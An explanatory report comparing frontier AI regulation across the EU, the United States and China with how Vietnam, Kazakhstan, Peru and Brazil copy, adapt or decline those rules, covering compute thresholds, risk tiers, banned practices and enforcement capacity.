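# How states outside the leading AI powers are adapting or rejecting frontier AI rules

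## What frontier AI rules are, and which states stand outside their making

Frontier AI rules are the laws, regulations and voluntary arrangements by which governments try to control frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, learns from large amounts of data, can perform many different tasks, and can serve as a component in other companies' products. Companies in the United States and China build frontier models, and the European Union has written the most complete legal rules for them in its AI Act of 2024. Most other governments get both the models and the legal templates for them from abroad.

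### Why some duties attach to the model and others to its use

Suppose a bank uses a language model to score loan applicants. Whether the scores are fair depends on the bank's data, its settings and how its staff use the results, and the model's developer may not know the bank is using it. A law can address unfair scoring by regulating the bank, which regulators call the "deployer" because it uses the system in its own work, or by regulating the "provider", the company that developed the scoring product and put it on the market.

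Other dangers arise in the model itself, before anyone has a use in mind, and deployers can do little about them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that training fixes a model's capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. Its example is sexual imagery of children. The developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can produce such images, but they can appear wherever people can reach the model. The same applies to the risks of mass harm known as catastrophic risks, which include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

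The distinction matters in practice for a state without frontier developers. It can inspect the bank, but the developer is a foreign company that the state "cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it.

Legislators also need a way to decide which models to regulate before anyone has measured what those models can do. The EU and California both use a compute threshold, which imposes legal duties when the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model exceeds a set amount. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations, and training one with 100 billion parameters on the same data takes about 10^25. Developers can calculate this in advance,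 but better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated.

### The European Union

According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Systems fall into four tiers. The first covers nine banned practices, listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading the emotions of employees or pupils. The second covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit. These are lawful, but the provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and pass a conformity assessment. The third requires disclosure, for instance from chatbots and generators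 of synthetic images, and the fourth covers all other systems, which the Act leaves unregulated.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and Parliament and the member states added one during negotiations. Every provider of such a model must now keep technical documentation for the regulator, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Commission's *General FAQ* counts access through an online interface or a cloud service as placing a model on the EU market, so a company cannot avoid these duties by keeping its servers elsewhere. As a working test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or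 video from text. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. A firm in Lima or Almaty that adapts an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, would rarely come near that threshold.

Heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate smaller models whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model should not be classified this way. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the provider must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect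 the model and its hardware against theft. Open-source models, which are otherwise exempt from the documentation duties, get no exemption if they are in this class.

The 10^25 figure dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated on 27 July 2026, still has the old number. A threshold meant for the few most advanced models is therefore coming to cover a much larger group, and any state that writes 10^25 into its own law will have the same problem.

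A Code of Practice fills in the detail, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a risk framework, decides beforehand which levels of risk it will accept, gives independent evaluators access, and withholds or withdraws a model that exceeds those levels. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The Act's duties are binding, but the Code is only a voluntary way for providers to show they have met them. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) correctly calls the Code voluntary guidance, but then wrongly states that non-EU companies must comply with all of it to enter the market. Signing does not give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act. Only harmonised standards can do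 that, and the Parliament's briefing notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on AI models through its AI Office. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents and access to a model, order measures to reduce risk, have a model taken off the market, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says its first choice is to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

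The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly changed the rules for systems and left the articles on model duties unchanged. Its largest effect is to delay the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The reasons given in the recitals are late technical standards and national authorities that did not yet exist. Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, gave a more political reason in the Council's announcement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, calling the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff in AI. But it banned AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, and it gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems that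 a developer builds on its own model.

In December 2026 the EU applies the AI Act's bans and its duties for AI model providers, but the high-risk chapter, which makes up most of the Act, has not yet taken effect. A parliament that copies that chapter now is adopting rules that nobody has enforced.

### The United States

Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. The closest thing to an American template is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Rather than listing risky uses, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its main duty falls only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents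 to the state. The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the 3% of turnover that the EU can fine a large company.

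*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that the EU's Code, SB 53 and similar state bills all require developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce risks. They differ in scope, with the EU covering more models and a wider set of harms, and on outside checks. California's legislators added a compulsory third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage. Illinois has since approved a bill that includes one.

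The federal government, which opposes such state laws, moved towards a framework of its own only after April 2026. That month Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, and the White House briefly considered a compulsory review before release. The executive order of June 2026 did not require one, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Participating companies give the government early access to their models, up to 30 days before release according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, has separate agreements with five developers.

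On 12 June the same government imposed a stricter measure, an export control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and its sister model Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. Washington had long limited exports of AI chips, but this directive restricted access to the models themselves. For other governments, it may be the more important American rule of 2026, because it affected their citizens and companies and their own laws could not have stopped it.

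### China

China regulates AI through a series of administrative measures rather than a single law. These cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and sit beneath broader statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. The central measures, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have been in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public inside China, but not to research or internal use. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, providers must complete this process before launching a public chatbot.

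The assessment deals largely with the content a service generates. The Interim Measures require output to uphold "core socialist values". In a technical document issued in February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee tells providers to test their models against at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, with incitement to subvert state power near the top of the list. Under labelling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025, providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video with both a noticeable sign and hidden data in the file, and platforms must check for the marks.

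Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added AI to the statute for the first time. The new article commits the state to support research, training data and computing power, and to strengthen ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It places no specific duty on developers. None of these texts contains a compute threshold, so a very powerful model that stays inside a laboratory does not face the full process required of a small model with a large audience.

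### The outside states

Schwab and colleagues use the term "AI middle power" for influential jurisdictions without a frontier developer. They define a frontier developer using California's threshold of 10^26 operations, which makes the EU a middle power because France's Mistral AI falls below it. This report instead counts the EU as a leading AI power, alongside the United States and China, because other legislatures draw on its AI Act. The report treats all other states as outside states and focuses mostly on ten of them.

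Income is only a rough guide to which states belong in this group. In the World Bank's July 2025 classification, India, Kenya, Nigeria and, narrowly, Vietnam were lower-middle-income countries, while Brazil, Iran, Kazakhstan and Peru were upper-middle-income, as was China. Chile and Russia were high-income. Chile belongs in the group because its legislators are working on the same kind of bill as Brazil's, and Russia because of the sanctions that the United States, the EU and their allies imposed after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Iran has faced American sanctions for decades, and UN and EU sanctions lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal came back into force in September 2025. South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all rich and active in AI policy, appear only for comparison.

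### Telling copying from adapting and resisting

A statute can adopt the EU's approach in one article and reject it in the next, so it is more useful to compare individual provisions than whole statutes. A provision copies a foreign rule if it repeats the rule's category or number and puts the same duty on the same actor. Typical features of the EU text are a closed list of banned practices that includes social scoring, a list of high-risk uses, a distinction between providers and deployers, a training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and fines set as a share of worldwide turnover. A requirement to publish a catastrophic-risk framework points to California, and a requirement for algorithm filing with a security assessment before public launch points to China.

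A provision adapts a foreign rule if it keeps the rule's basic mechanism but changes what triggers the duty, who bears it, who enforces it or the penalty for a breach. South Korea adapted the compute threshold this way, setting its own at 10^26.

A state counts as resisting a foreign category only if its government considers the category in an official document and declines it, or adopts a rule that works against it, for example by reserving part of the market for domestic models. The absence of an AI law does not show resistance, since the government may simply not have written one yet. Similar wording can also wrongly suggest that a country copied the EU, which modelled its definition of an AI system on that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The other country may have used the same source. Statutes don't capture all of the EU's influence either, because the "Brussels effect",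 the spread of EU rules abroad, also works through companies that apply those rules everywhere. Any of these provisions may be binding law, which a court or regulator can enforce, or soft law, such as guidance and strategies, which they cannot.

Outside states have five main options. They can pass a comprehensive AI law on the European pattern, as Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru have done and as legislators in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria propose. They can rely on existing law and add guidance, as India has done. They can build a national regime around domestic models under state control, as Russia and Iran are trying to do. They can regulate only the domestic use of frontier models and not the models themselves, an approach that the analyst Anton Leicht considers tractable, according to Schwab and colleagues. Or they can negotiate jointly with developers and leading powers, hoping for better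 terms than any of them could get alone.

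## The case for a comprehensive AI law, and what Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru have enacted

Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru brought general AI rules into force between January and March 2026. They took many ideas from the EU AI Act but reworked them heavily and left out its chapter on general-purpose models.

### The argument for a single law

Supporters of a comprehensive law mainly want legal certainty. When Nguyen Manh Hung, Vietnam's minister of science and technology, presented his government's bill in 2025, Hanoi Times reported the reasoning that technology was moving faster than the law and that a single framework would close the gaps while leaving room for research. Vietnam already had a chapter on AI in a recent law on the digital technology industry, and separate rules on data, cybersecurity and intellectual property. A company selling diagnostic software to a hospital would have had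 to work out from all of these who was responsible for a wrong diagnosis. Kazakhstan's legislators linked certainty to investment, listing "favorable conditions for attracting investments" among the objectives of their law.

The argument for protecting citizens through law is that it can give an injured person a legal claim, which guidance cannot do. Under Vietnam's law, if a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim. A patient can therefore sue the local hospital that used the system instead of a software company abroad. The hospital can recover the money from the provider or developer only if they have agreed to that, and otherwise bears the loss itself.

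The market access argument is harder to assess. Hạo Thiên, in *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation*, reported the view that Vietnam's rules should match international practice so that its companies stay competitive. Matching rules would reduce paperwork, because a Vietnamese exporter that has already documented a product for European customers could use the same file at home. Vietnam's law also encourages countries to recognise each other's conformity assessments. But recognition must be mutual to open a market, and Vietnam's law can't require other countries to accept Vietnamese assessments.

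A better economic reason for a national law comes from doubts about the Brussels effect. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that compliance with AI rules is divisible. A company can sell the same model everywhere but give full documentation only to European customers and the minimum to everyone else, because the documents cost little compared with the model. If so, European law will not bring other countries the same level of disclosure, and they will have to demand it themselves.

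The last argument is digital sovereignty. In an interview for Hạo Thiên's *Artificial Intelligence Law helps Vietnam enter the race to master technology*, a deputy director of Vietnam's National Institute of Digital Technology and Digital Transformation described the law as a commitment to mastering the technology as well as a tool for managing it. On this view, a state should set the terms for foreign systems and also build its own, and one law can serve both aims.

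*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists the main parts of the EU's AI Act. Vietnam enacted some version of all of them except the rules for general-purpose models. Kazakhstan and Peru also left out those rules, and they set up much less of the system for assessment and penalties than Vietnam did.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's National Assembly passed Law 134/2025/QH15 on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026) describes many of its concepts as taken from the EU AI Act. The law covers both foreign and Vietnamese organisations involved in AI activities in the country, and exempts defence, security and cryptography, according to LuatVietnam's English translation, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025).

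The law has three risk tiers where the EU has four, because it deals with banned conduct in a separate article. A high-risk system could do significant damage to life, health, rights, public interests or national security. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. Everything else is low-risk.

Providers classify their own systems by risk. For a medium- or high-risk system, the provider prepares a dossier and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal before putting the system into service. Decree 142, which the government issued on 30 April 2026 to implement the law, makes this a self-declaration. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), the portal automatically returns an identification code and a confirmation.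 Officials review systems afterwards, inspecting high-risk ones periodically, supervising medium-risk ones through reports and sample tests, and checking low-risk ones mainly after an incident or complaint. If they find a false declaration, they can order the provider to reclassify the system or suspend its use.

Providers of high-risk systems have duties similar to those in the EU Act. They must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and activity logs, and design their systems so that people can intervene. They also need a conformity assessment, which an accredited body must carry out for systems on a special certification list. Other providers may assess themselves. To protect trade secrets, the law does not require providers to hand over source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters when they explain their systems to the authorities. After a serious incident,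 providers and deployers must file a preliminary report within 72 hours if the case is urgent and within five working days if it is not.

How much all this covers depends on a list that the prime minister issued as Decision 33, in force since 15 August 2026 according to Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology's *Promulgating the List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026). MLex's *Vietnam releases official list of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counted 46 systems: 31 in transport, seven in ethnicity and religion, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in litigation. The list differs greatly from the European one. It has a category for religious and ethnic affairs, which concern the state, but none for software that sorts job applications, a standard European example of high risk. Tilleke & Gibbins note that many of the systems count as high-risk only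 when someone relies on the AI's output alone to make a decision. A company can take such a system out of the class by adding meaningful human review.

The grace periods are short by European standards. Systems already running when the law took effect have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Under Decision 33, high-risk systems launched in the six months after the list took effect also have until March.

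Foreign providers of high-risk systems must keep a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system needs certification, they must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Decree 142 does not explain how this applies to a service run entirely from abroad. Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister signed decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence* records that the government considered requiring local operations during the consultation on the decree, but dropped the idea from the final text. Another form of localisation remains, because important AI applications in essential sectors that the prime minister lists must run on "national AI infrastructure", a network that the state coordinates and partly owns.

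The law mentions general-purpose models only to promote their development. One article commits the state to building them as a public service, including language models for Vietnamese and the country's minority languages, and another gives research on them priority for funding. The law does not require companies to test general-purpose models, limit their capabilities or notify anyone that they exist. Decree 142 takes the same approach. According to the legal information site index.vn, providers must classify AI systems, but must classify models only when they are components of a system.

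Vietnam's law places some duties on frontier developers. A developer that offers a chatbot in Vietnam is the provider of a system, so it must make sure that users know they are talking to a machine and must put machine-readable marks on generated audio, images and video. The law also defines "developer" to include anyone who trains a model. After a serious incident, developers must notify the authorities and help to fix, suspend or recall the system. The provision closest to addressing the risk of losing control of AI is a ban on disabling the mechanisms that let people supervise and stop a system. The ban applies to people who tamper with these controls and does not require developers to show that the controls work.

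Vietnam's drafters knew the European alternative well. The National Assembly's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), a draft dated two months before the vote, had a section on general-purpose models. Every developer would have had to assess risks, keep technical files and give information to companies building on the model, with some relief for open-source releases. Heavier duties would have applied to a model with "systemic risk", meaning one that had high-impact capabilities, crossed a technical threshold set by the government, or was designated by a national AI committee. Its provider would have had largely the same duties as in the EU, including notification before release, and the same right to argue that the model posed no systemic risk. The authorities could have suspended a model or banned it from the Vietnamese market.

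The draft improved on the EU law in one respect by leaving the threshold to the government, which would have spared Vietnam the EU's trouble with a fixed number. None of the draft's duties for AI models reached the final text. Vietnam considered the EU's category of model duties in an official document and declined it, so the omission counts as resistance rather than mere absence.

### Kazakhstan

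Kazakhstan's Law 230-VIII, signed on 17 November 2025, came into force on 18 January 2026. Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an unofficial English translation, has minimal-, medium- and high-risk classes that resemble the EU's. The law assigns systems to these classes based on what would happen if they broke down or stopped, whereas the EU looks mainly at what a system is for. A system is high-risk if its disruption could cause an emergency or significant harm to defence, the economy, infrastructure or people's lives.

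Engineers classify power stations this way, but the method can miss the harms that European legislators had in mind. Credit software that unfairly rejects one group of applicants might run for years without a fault. The law prohibits discrimination as a general principle, but unfairness alone would not move the software into a higher risk class.

A second scale classifies systems by autonomy. At low autonomy, a person always makes the final choice. At medium autonomy, the system decides, but people can correct or cancel the decision. At high autonomy, correction is impossible or excluded. The legislators could have used this last category as the basis for rules on systems that escape human control, but they left the rules for highly autonomous systems to other statutes.

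In Kazakhstan's law, the article on risk management follows the EU AI Act most closely. It lists the same steps as Article 9 of the Act, in nearly the same words: identify known and predictable risks, assess them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures. The EU imposes these steps only on high-risk systems, whereas Kazakhstan imposes them on the owners and holders of all AI systems and requires an update at least once a year. Kazakhstan's rule is stricter on paper, but in practice it gives a small shop with a customer-service bot the same general duty as the operator of an electricity grid.

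The labelling rule bans distributing AI-generated images, video, audio or text that imitates a real person or invents an event, unless the content has both a machine-readable mark and a warning that people can notice. Sellers who produce goods or services with AI must also tell their users.

The law regulates systems that serve the state mainly through information security requirements. High-risk systems that form part of critical communications infrastructure, or that generate official electronic records, must meet the security requirements for state systems, even if a private company owns them. Anyone processing restricted data must either use "local" systems, which their owners train and run without a connection to public networks, or follow further rules for using open ones. State bodies other than the security services must also share data with the operator of a national AI platform.

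Independent checking is mostly optional in Kazakhstan. Government agencies in each industry publish lists of "trusted" high-risk systems, and owners must undergo an audit only if they want a system listed. Otherwise they classify it privately. The law omits the EU's compulsory conformity assessment, catalogue of high-risk uses and requirement that foreign providers appoint a representative. It also sets no fines and refers to other legislation for liability.

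The law has no rules for general-purpose models. It defines an AI model as software for "specialized tasks", which is nearly the opposite of the EU's definition of a general-purpose model. However, developers training any kind of model may use copyrighted works only if the author has not prohibited it in machine-readable form. European copyright law has a similar opt-out.

### Peru

Peru legislated in two stages. In July 2023, Congress passed Law 31814, a short statute that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, promotes AI within the country's digital transformation and sets out principles. The important rules came in a regulation, Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, which the government published on 9 September 2025. It has been in force since 22 January 2026, according to *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), a notice from the law firm Osterling.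 CELE, a Buenos Aires research centre on freedom of expression, also finds that the important rules are in the regulation, and that it broadly follows the European risk model.

Peru's *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, 2025) divides AI uses into prohibited, high-risk and all others. Its high-risk list resembles the European Union's much more than Vietnam's does. It includes hiring and dismissal, credit scoring, access to social programmes and health services, the assessment of schoolchildren, and the management of essential infrastructure. A company developing or using a high-risk system must tell users what the system does, keep a record of its data sources and logic, and give trained staff the power to stop or overrule it.

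The regulation requires much more of the state than of business. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before developing or deploying it. This check before use is one of Europe's central ideas, but the regulation makes it voluntary for private companies, and the government promises recognition to those that do it. Public bodies must also audit the security of their AI systems and publish the source code of any they have paid for with public money.

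The duties are being phased in. They began in September 2026 for national government and for companies using AI in health, education, justice, security and finance. They extend to transport, commerce and employment in 2027, to mining, energy, agriculture and manufacturing in 2028, and to all remaining uses in 2029. Small companies have at least two years, and most of the public-sector duties are optional for the smallest categories of municipality. The bans, which are not phased in, have applied since January.

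Peru's regulation defines an AI-based system much as the OECD does and has no separate category for general-purpose models. This explains why two assessments of Peru seem to conflict. The foundation president Vilas Dhar, in a foreword to *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), calls Peru's law one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South. Schwab and colleagues found only one kind of Peruvian rule aimed at general-purpose AI, a prohibition in criminal law.

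Dhar was writing about breadth. The index assesses how well governments protect people, in areas from workers' rights to the state's own use of algorithms, and a regulation that covers schools, hospitals, employers, banks and ministries does well on it. Schwab and colleagues counted a rule only if its text defined a class of general-purpose models or addressed a danger specific to them, such as loss of control or realistic synthetic media. A regulation on "AI-based systems" does not meet that test, however many sectors it covers. A criminal law can meet it by naming AI-generated material. Peru's Congress has legislated against the criminal misuse of AI through reforms such as Law 32314, which are separate from the government's regulation.

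Both findings are therefore correct, but Dhar's description of the rules as "comprehensive" fits their range better than their legal force, since a Peruvian company can skip the impact assessment without breaking any rule. The index also covers only the period up to 30 September 2025, when the regulation had been published for three weeks and had not yet taken effect.

### What happened to the European bans

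The bans show in detail how each country reworked the European text.

| Practice banned in the EU | Vietnam | Kazakhstan | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating behaviour | Ban, if the system imitates real people or events and causes serious harm | Ban | Ban |
| Exploiting vulnerable people | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Social scoring | No specific ban; the October 2025 draft had one | Ban, unless another law allows it | Ban, if the results are discriminatory or disproportionate |
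| Predicting crime from a personal profile | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban |
| Scraping faces to build databases | No specific ban; the October 2025 draft had one | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| Reading emotions at work or school | No specific ban | Ban in any setting without consent, unless another law allows it | Lawful, as a high-risk use |
| Inferring sensitive traits from biometric data | No specific ban | Ban, if the purpose is discrimination | Ban |
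| Live biometric identification in public | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban, with exceptions for a long list of crimes |

Vietnam and Kazakhstan kept the bans on manipulation and exploitation, which mostly restrain companies and fraudsters, but dropped or qualified the ones that would restrain the state. Neither has a specific rule against live facial recognition by the police or against predicting who will commit a crime, and Kazakhstan's parliament can authorise social scoring with an ordinary statute. Vietnam's legislators added a ban on fake content that seriously endangers national security or social order, which protects the state as well as its citizens.

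Peru kept more of these limits and adapted them to local concerns. Its police may use live biometric identification when investigating extortion, contract killing and illegal mining, among many other crimes. The regulation also goes beyond the EU's list by banning autonomous lethal systems in civilian life and mass surveillance that has no legal basis.

### Can these states apply the laws?

The usual objection is that such laws need inspectors, engineers and lawyers whom middle-income governments do not have. In their index, Adams and colleagues found signs of implementation in 55% of cases where countries had an active AI framework, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. Those figures predate the entry into force of the laws in Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru, so they are a reason for doubt about all three but do not measure their performance. Robert Opp, the chief digital officer of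 the United Nations Development Programme, argues in the same index that low scores reflect shortages of money, technical skill and bargaining power more than a lack of ambition.

Supporters of the laws can reply that the drafters planned for small staffs. Vietnam's providers classify their own systems, most can use their own assessors, and small companies are entitled to free template files and self-assessment tools. The government also accepts equivalent international documentation. Digital Policy Alert notes that Decree 142 divides oversight among several authorities, so the science ministry does not have to supervise every system alone. Vietnam's list of 46 high-risk systems is much easier to police than a broad description of risky uses. In Kazakhstan, owners classify their own systems, and those who want them officially recognized as trusted arrange an audit.

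Self-classification answers only part of the objection. It saves officials work at the start, but it gives every provider a reason to choose a lower risk class, and whether providers answer honestly depends on how likely it is that someone competent will check. Vietnam's notification portal was also late. Tilleke & Gibbins reported on 5 June 2026, three months after the law took effect, that the portal had not opened and that the government had announced no formal alternative way to file.

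Governments have had little time to enforce these laws. Vietnam's main deadline for high-risk systems is three months away, and the law leaves the details of administrative penalties to the government. Peru's first private-sector duties took effect only three months ago. Kazakhstan has no comparable grace period, but its law depends on penalties in other statutes.

The objection is strongest in Peru. The decree requires a digital secretariat in the prime minister's office to supervise the rules, monitor prohibited and high-risk uses, write guidelines, train public bodies and manage a test environment for new systems, all within existing budgets. The secretariat can demand information and issue warnings, but the regulation gives it no power to fine companies. The secretariat must pass suspected violations to other bodies, such as the data protection or consumer authority, which can act only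 where their own laws apply. A bill before Peru's Congress would make any breach of the AI law or its regulation punishable under each sector's existing rules.

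## Comprehensive bills that have not passed in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria

Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill, PL 2338/2023, that includes duties for developers of general-purpose models, of the kind Vietnam's National Assembly dropped. The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, for two years. Chile, Kenya and Nigeria also have AI bills with European features, but none of them has become law.

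### What Brazil's bill would require

A commission of jurists prepared a draft in 2022, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill in May 2023. The bill ranks AI systems by their effects on people's lives and fundamental rights. The top class, "excessive risk", covers banned uses, including harmful manipulation, predicting crime from personality traits, social scoring by public authorities, autonomous weapons, and live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for the police. The high-risk class includes hiring and dismissal, student selection, access to public benefits, medical diagnosis, border control and self-driving vehicles. Companies behind high-risk systems would have to test them, keep records, reduce discriminatory bias, allow for human oversight and assess the impact on fundamental rights.

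The bill would give individuals more rights than the EU AI Act does. If a high-risk system rejected a job applicant, the applicant could demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. The EU Act includes a right to an explanation but leaves the other two largely to data protection law.

Before releasing general-purpose or generative AI, the developer must make a preliminary assessment of its risks, including any "systemic risk". The bill only recommends this assessment for other systems. If there is systemic risk, the developer must also describe the model, document its tests and the risks it could not remove, use only lawfully collected training data, publish a summary of that data, and write instructions for companies that build on the model.

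Brazil's Senate borrowed the European term "systemic risk" but changed its meaning. The bill has no compute threshold and instead defines the term by significant harm to individual and social rights. Developers therefore can't calculate beforehand whether the heavier duties apply, and regulators would have to write criteria or argue each case. The definition also suits discrimination and disinformation better than the capabilities that worry safety researchers. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon threatens the right to life, but the definition doesn't require regulators to look for that ability.

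The bill would require developers and deployers to report serious incidents, such as danger to life, interruption of critical infrastructure, major damage to property or the environment, and grave violations of fundamental rights. The regulator would set the reporting deadline.

Brazil's AI bill would allow fines of up to R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation, or 2% of a company group's revenue in Brazil. Both figures come from the country's data protection law, which caps fines at R$50 million per violation. If regulators read the AI bill the same way, the maximum fine for a group earning more than R$2.5 billion a year in Brazil would be less than 2% of that revenue. The EU's fines are based on worldwide turnover and have no such cap. The bill also allows orders to suspend a system, which would probably matter more to a large foreign developer than the fine.

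A National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA) would enforce the law. The data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate the system and supervise areas without their own regulator, while bodies such as the central bank and the telecoms agency would apply the law in their own sectors. This design uses staff that Brazil already has, but it created a constitutional problem for the bill.

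### From a unanimous vote to an unfinished report

Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça* reports that the bill was delayed in the Senate because industry and large technology companies feared excessive regulation and objected to liability for content. The rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, removed some of the costlier provisions and confined most governance duties to high-risk systems. Senators also removed social media recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list. According to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), the Senate committee then approved the text without a roll call, after a deal between the party groups. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, date that approval to 5 December 2024. The full Senate passed the bill unanimously on 10 December.

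A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In December 2025 the government sent Congress a second bill, which would establish the SIA and formally name the ANPD as its coordinator, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). The Senate's text already did both, but under Brazil's constitution only the president can introduce bills that create executive bodies or give them new functions. A company fined under the Senate's system could have challenged the law in court on that ground. The government's bill removes that ground for a challenge but leaves deputies with two texts to reconcile.

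Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, agreed with Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur there, that Ribeiro would deliver his report on 19 May 2026 and the full Chamber would vote on 27 May. They missed both dates. PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026) reported in early June that Motta was still aiming for a vote by the end of the month. On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week, saying that Ribeiro had not finished the report, other bills were blocking the agenda, and the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The talks matter because the bill began in the Senate and returns there if deputies amend it. Senators can then reject the changes and restore their own version. By mid-July, congressional leaders had put off the vote until after the October elections,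 according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won re-election in October, but his opponents gained seats in Congress. The right-wing Liberal Party will have 121 of the 513 deputies and 28 of the 81 senators when the new Congress meets in February 2027. In *Will Brazil Approve Digital Markets Bill Before New Congress Takes Office?*, Fleck and Martins (2026) expect technology regulation to become extremely difficult after that. They write that the party will have enough seats to reject bills, but it would need allies in both houses to do so. The party also hasn't always opposed AI regulation, as Gomes, who steered the bill through the Senate, is a member.

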